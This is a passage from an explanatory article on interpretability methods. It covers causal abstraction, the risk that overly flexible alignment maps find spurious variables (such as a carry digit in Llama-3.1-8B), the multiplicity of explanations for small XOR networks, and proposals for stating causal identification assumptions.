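They then trained a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two of the coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than the map in DAS. In Pythia-1B, swapping one of those coordinates made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

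The carry digit is a more worrying case, because researchers have seriously looked for it, whereas nobody would propose that rule as an explanation of Pythia. Llama-3.1-8B answers 99.1% of two-digit additions correctly, yet DAS had failed to find a carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible map succeeded. To find out why, the researchers moved states to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry lay on opposite sides along one diagonal, but the answer changed by 10 only along the other diagonal. All the original problems lay in a region in the middle, where the answer stayed the same. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

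Deleting the whole plane left Llama's accuracy at 98.8%, slightly below the average of 99.12% after deleting random planes. Because of this small gap, and because other components might have compensated for the missing plane, the deletion alone doesn't prove that Llama doesn't use the plane. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a real carry, because the researchers could use the same difference between problems to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.

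### New inputs and random networks

A map that has only memorised answers should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment by Sutter and colleagues (2025), the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed on the untrained 410M model but still reached a perfect IIA on the trained one. Linear maps also did reasonably well on the trained model.

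Testing the map on unfamiliar names is the best reply to the triviality theorem, because it distinguishes a network that can do the task from one that cannot. It also shows that researchers need to decide which parts of the test inputs should be new. Holding back whole sentences was not enough, because the map could still exploit familiar names.

Comparing a trained network with a random one is less useful without new inputs. With a flexible map and familiar names, a random network can score 100%, so the trained network cannot score higher. The comparison was informative in Wu and colleagues' search of Alpaca, which used rotations.

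Passing both tests still does not show that the network uses the order of the names. Training could make the order easy to decode from a state even if later layers do not rely on it. A flexible map could then detect the order and change the answer through an unrelated direction, as in the gender example. Such a map would work on new names in the trained network and fail in the random one. The parasite features in Pythia and Llama also passed on held-out test data. Success on new data rules out memorised answers, but the map may still be making a general connection that the network does not make.

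Another proposal is to penalise complex maps, but nobody has found a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers debating probes proposed several measures of complexity without settling this question, and Sutter and colleagues think researchers using causal abstraction now face the same choice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. If both a map and its inverse had to meet that condition, only rotations and reflections would remain, which would exclude the general map in the gender example.

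*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its measure cannot rule out maps contrived to pass it. It suggests three partial remedies: assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, penalising maps that hide a causal influence, and intervening on several variables at once. The last would catch some maps that work only when one variable is exchanged at a time. None would catch the lookup table, because the 2025 theorem already covers exchanges of several variables.

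### What it takes to implement an algorithm

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping between a system's physical states and the computation's states, almost anything implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations to each other. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that under the 2025 theorem, the problem returns even with this causal requirement, because the mapping may redefine what counts as a part.

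They illustrate this with the task of judging two pairs of objects. Suppose that instead of checking each pair separately, as the usual algorithm does, a circuit computes

D₁ = whether the first pair matches

D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four objects

and outputs D₂. The circuit has no variable for the second pair. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so an invertible map can replace D₂ with "D₁ equals D₂" and recover the usual algorithm. The matching interventions are odd, though. To change only the result for the first pair, the researcher has to fix D₁ and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that looks at the second pair alone.

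Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some such redefinition of variables. They are inclined to think this condition is also sufficient when the aim is to explain one fixed pattern of inputs and outputs. Researchers can use such an explanation to predict which interventions will produce which answers, and many accounts of causal explanation require nothing more.

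The choice of map matters when researchers also want to predict what the system will do with new inputs, as they usually do. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the usual algorithm, we would expect the child to compare pairs of arrows too. The explanation supports that prediction only if the arrows feed into the same internal variables. A map that follows how the system encodes things might give us reason to expect this, but a contrived map does not. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that causal variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

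On this view, how strict the map must be depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. That works for claims that a network "implements" an algorithm, but "uses this concept" normally describes what happens when nobody intervenes. Researchers can control Llama's answer through the carry feature, even on new problems, yet the feature is a poor guide to how Llama adds. Geiger and colleagues themselves adopt a stricter standard for representation: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be capable of misrepresenting the property. A probe tests only whether the state carries the information. An exchange can create a misrepresentation, such as a state for "match" when the pair does not match, but the result is evidence of use only if the network would normally respond to that state in the same way.

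### Many explanations of one network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers analyzed it in two ways.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers after everything else has been removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with their activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

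They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms had alignments with perfect IIA, 159 in total. These alignments used whole neurons, so the result doesn't depend on the unrestricted maps of the 2025 theorem.

The numbers grew with the size of the network, across networks trained on various logic gates:

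| Units per hidden layer | Median number of circuit interpretations | Median number of perfect alignments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. The researchers suggest that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity. This may also limit the number of explanations for large language models, which learn a vast number of tasks, but nobody can enumerate those explanations to check.

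Some of these explanations may be compatible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, but a value that passes through both hidden layers could be found in either. The tasks are also very easy to match, because a circuit only has to choose correctly between two answers on four kinds of input. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both had perfect IIA. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and the paper questions whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

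Researchers can conclude that a concept, such as a noun's grammatical number, matters without knowing which algorithm is right, provided that every algorithm that passes the test has a variable for it. If only some do, perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one of those is weak evidence that the concept matters. Researchers therefore learn more by testing plausible alternatives than by raising the score of the algorithm they prefer. Even if only one mapping passes, it can be wrong, because it might combine two directions that the network keeps separate.

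### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Economists expect a paper that claims a causal effect to state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data support that claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They list the main assumptions behind each method:

| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Probing followed by deletion | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; deletion removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept |
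| Activation patching | The patched components cover every causal route; patching activates no dormant routes; the output measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; training finds real alignments and not artefacts |

The list for causal abstraction should also include the class of maps allowed, since the triviality theorem shows that the result can depend entirely on it.

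Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a good score instead of arguing for these assumptions. A large patching effect, for example, does not show that the effect passed through the network's normal pathway. They ask researchers to state in the paper's abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

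In a check of ten well-known papers, none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers treated a score as support for a causal claim without treating the score and the claim as separate questions, and three more did so to some degree. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, set out to show how such scores can mislead.

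A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed any section in the main text. The coders often disagreed about what counted as disclosure, and Lin and Liu counted between 19 and 26 papers as substituting a score for an argument, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. Checking for a section is also a crude measure, since Wang and colleagues had none in their paper on the IOI circuit but still tested whether the circuit was complete and reported where it failed.

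The proposal would still have made a difference in the case of the carry digit. Researchers who reported only the successful exchange could have claimed that Llama-3.1-8B carries the one. Under Lin and Liu's rules, they would have had to state that the exchange changes the answer through the model's normal route, and say what result would count against that, such as Llama still adding almost perfectly with the two coordinates deleted.
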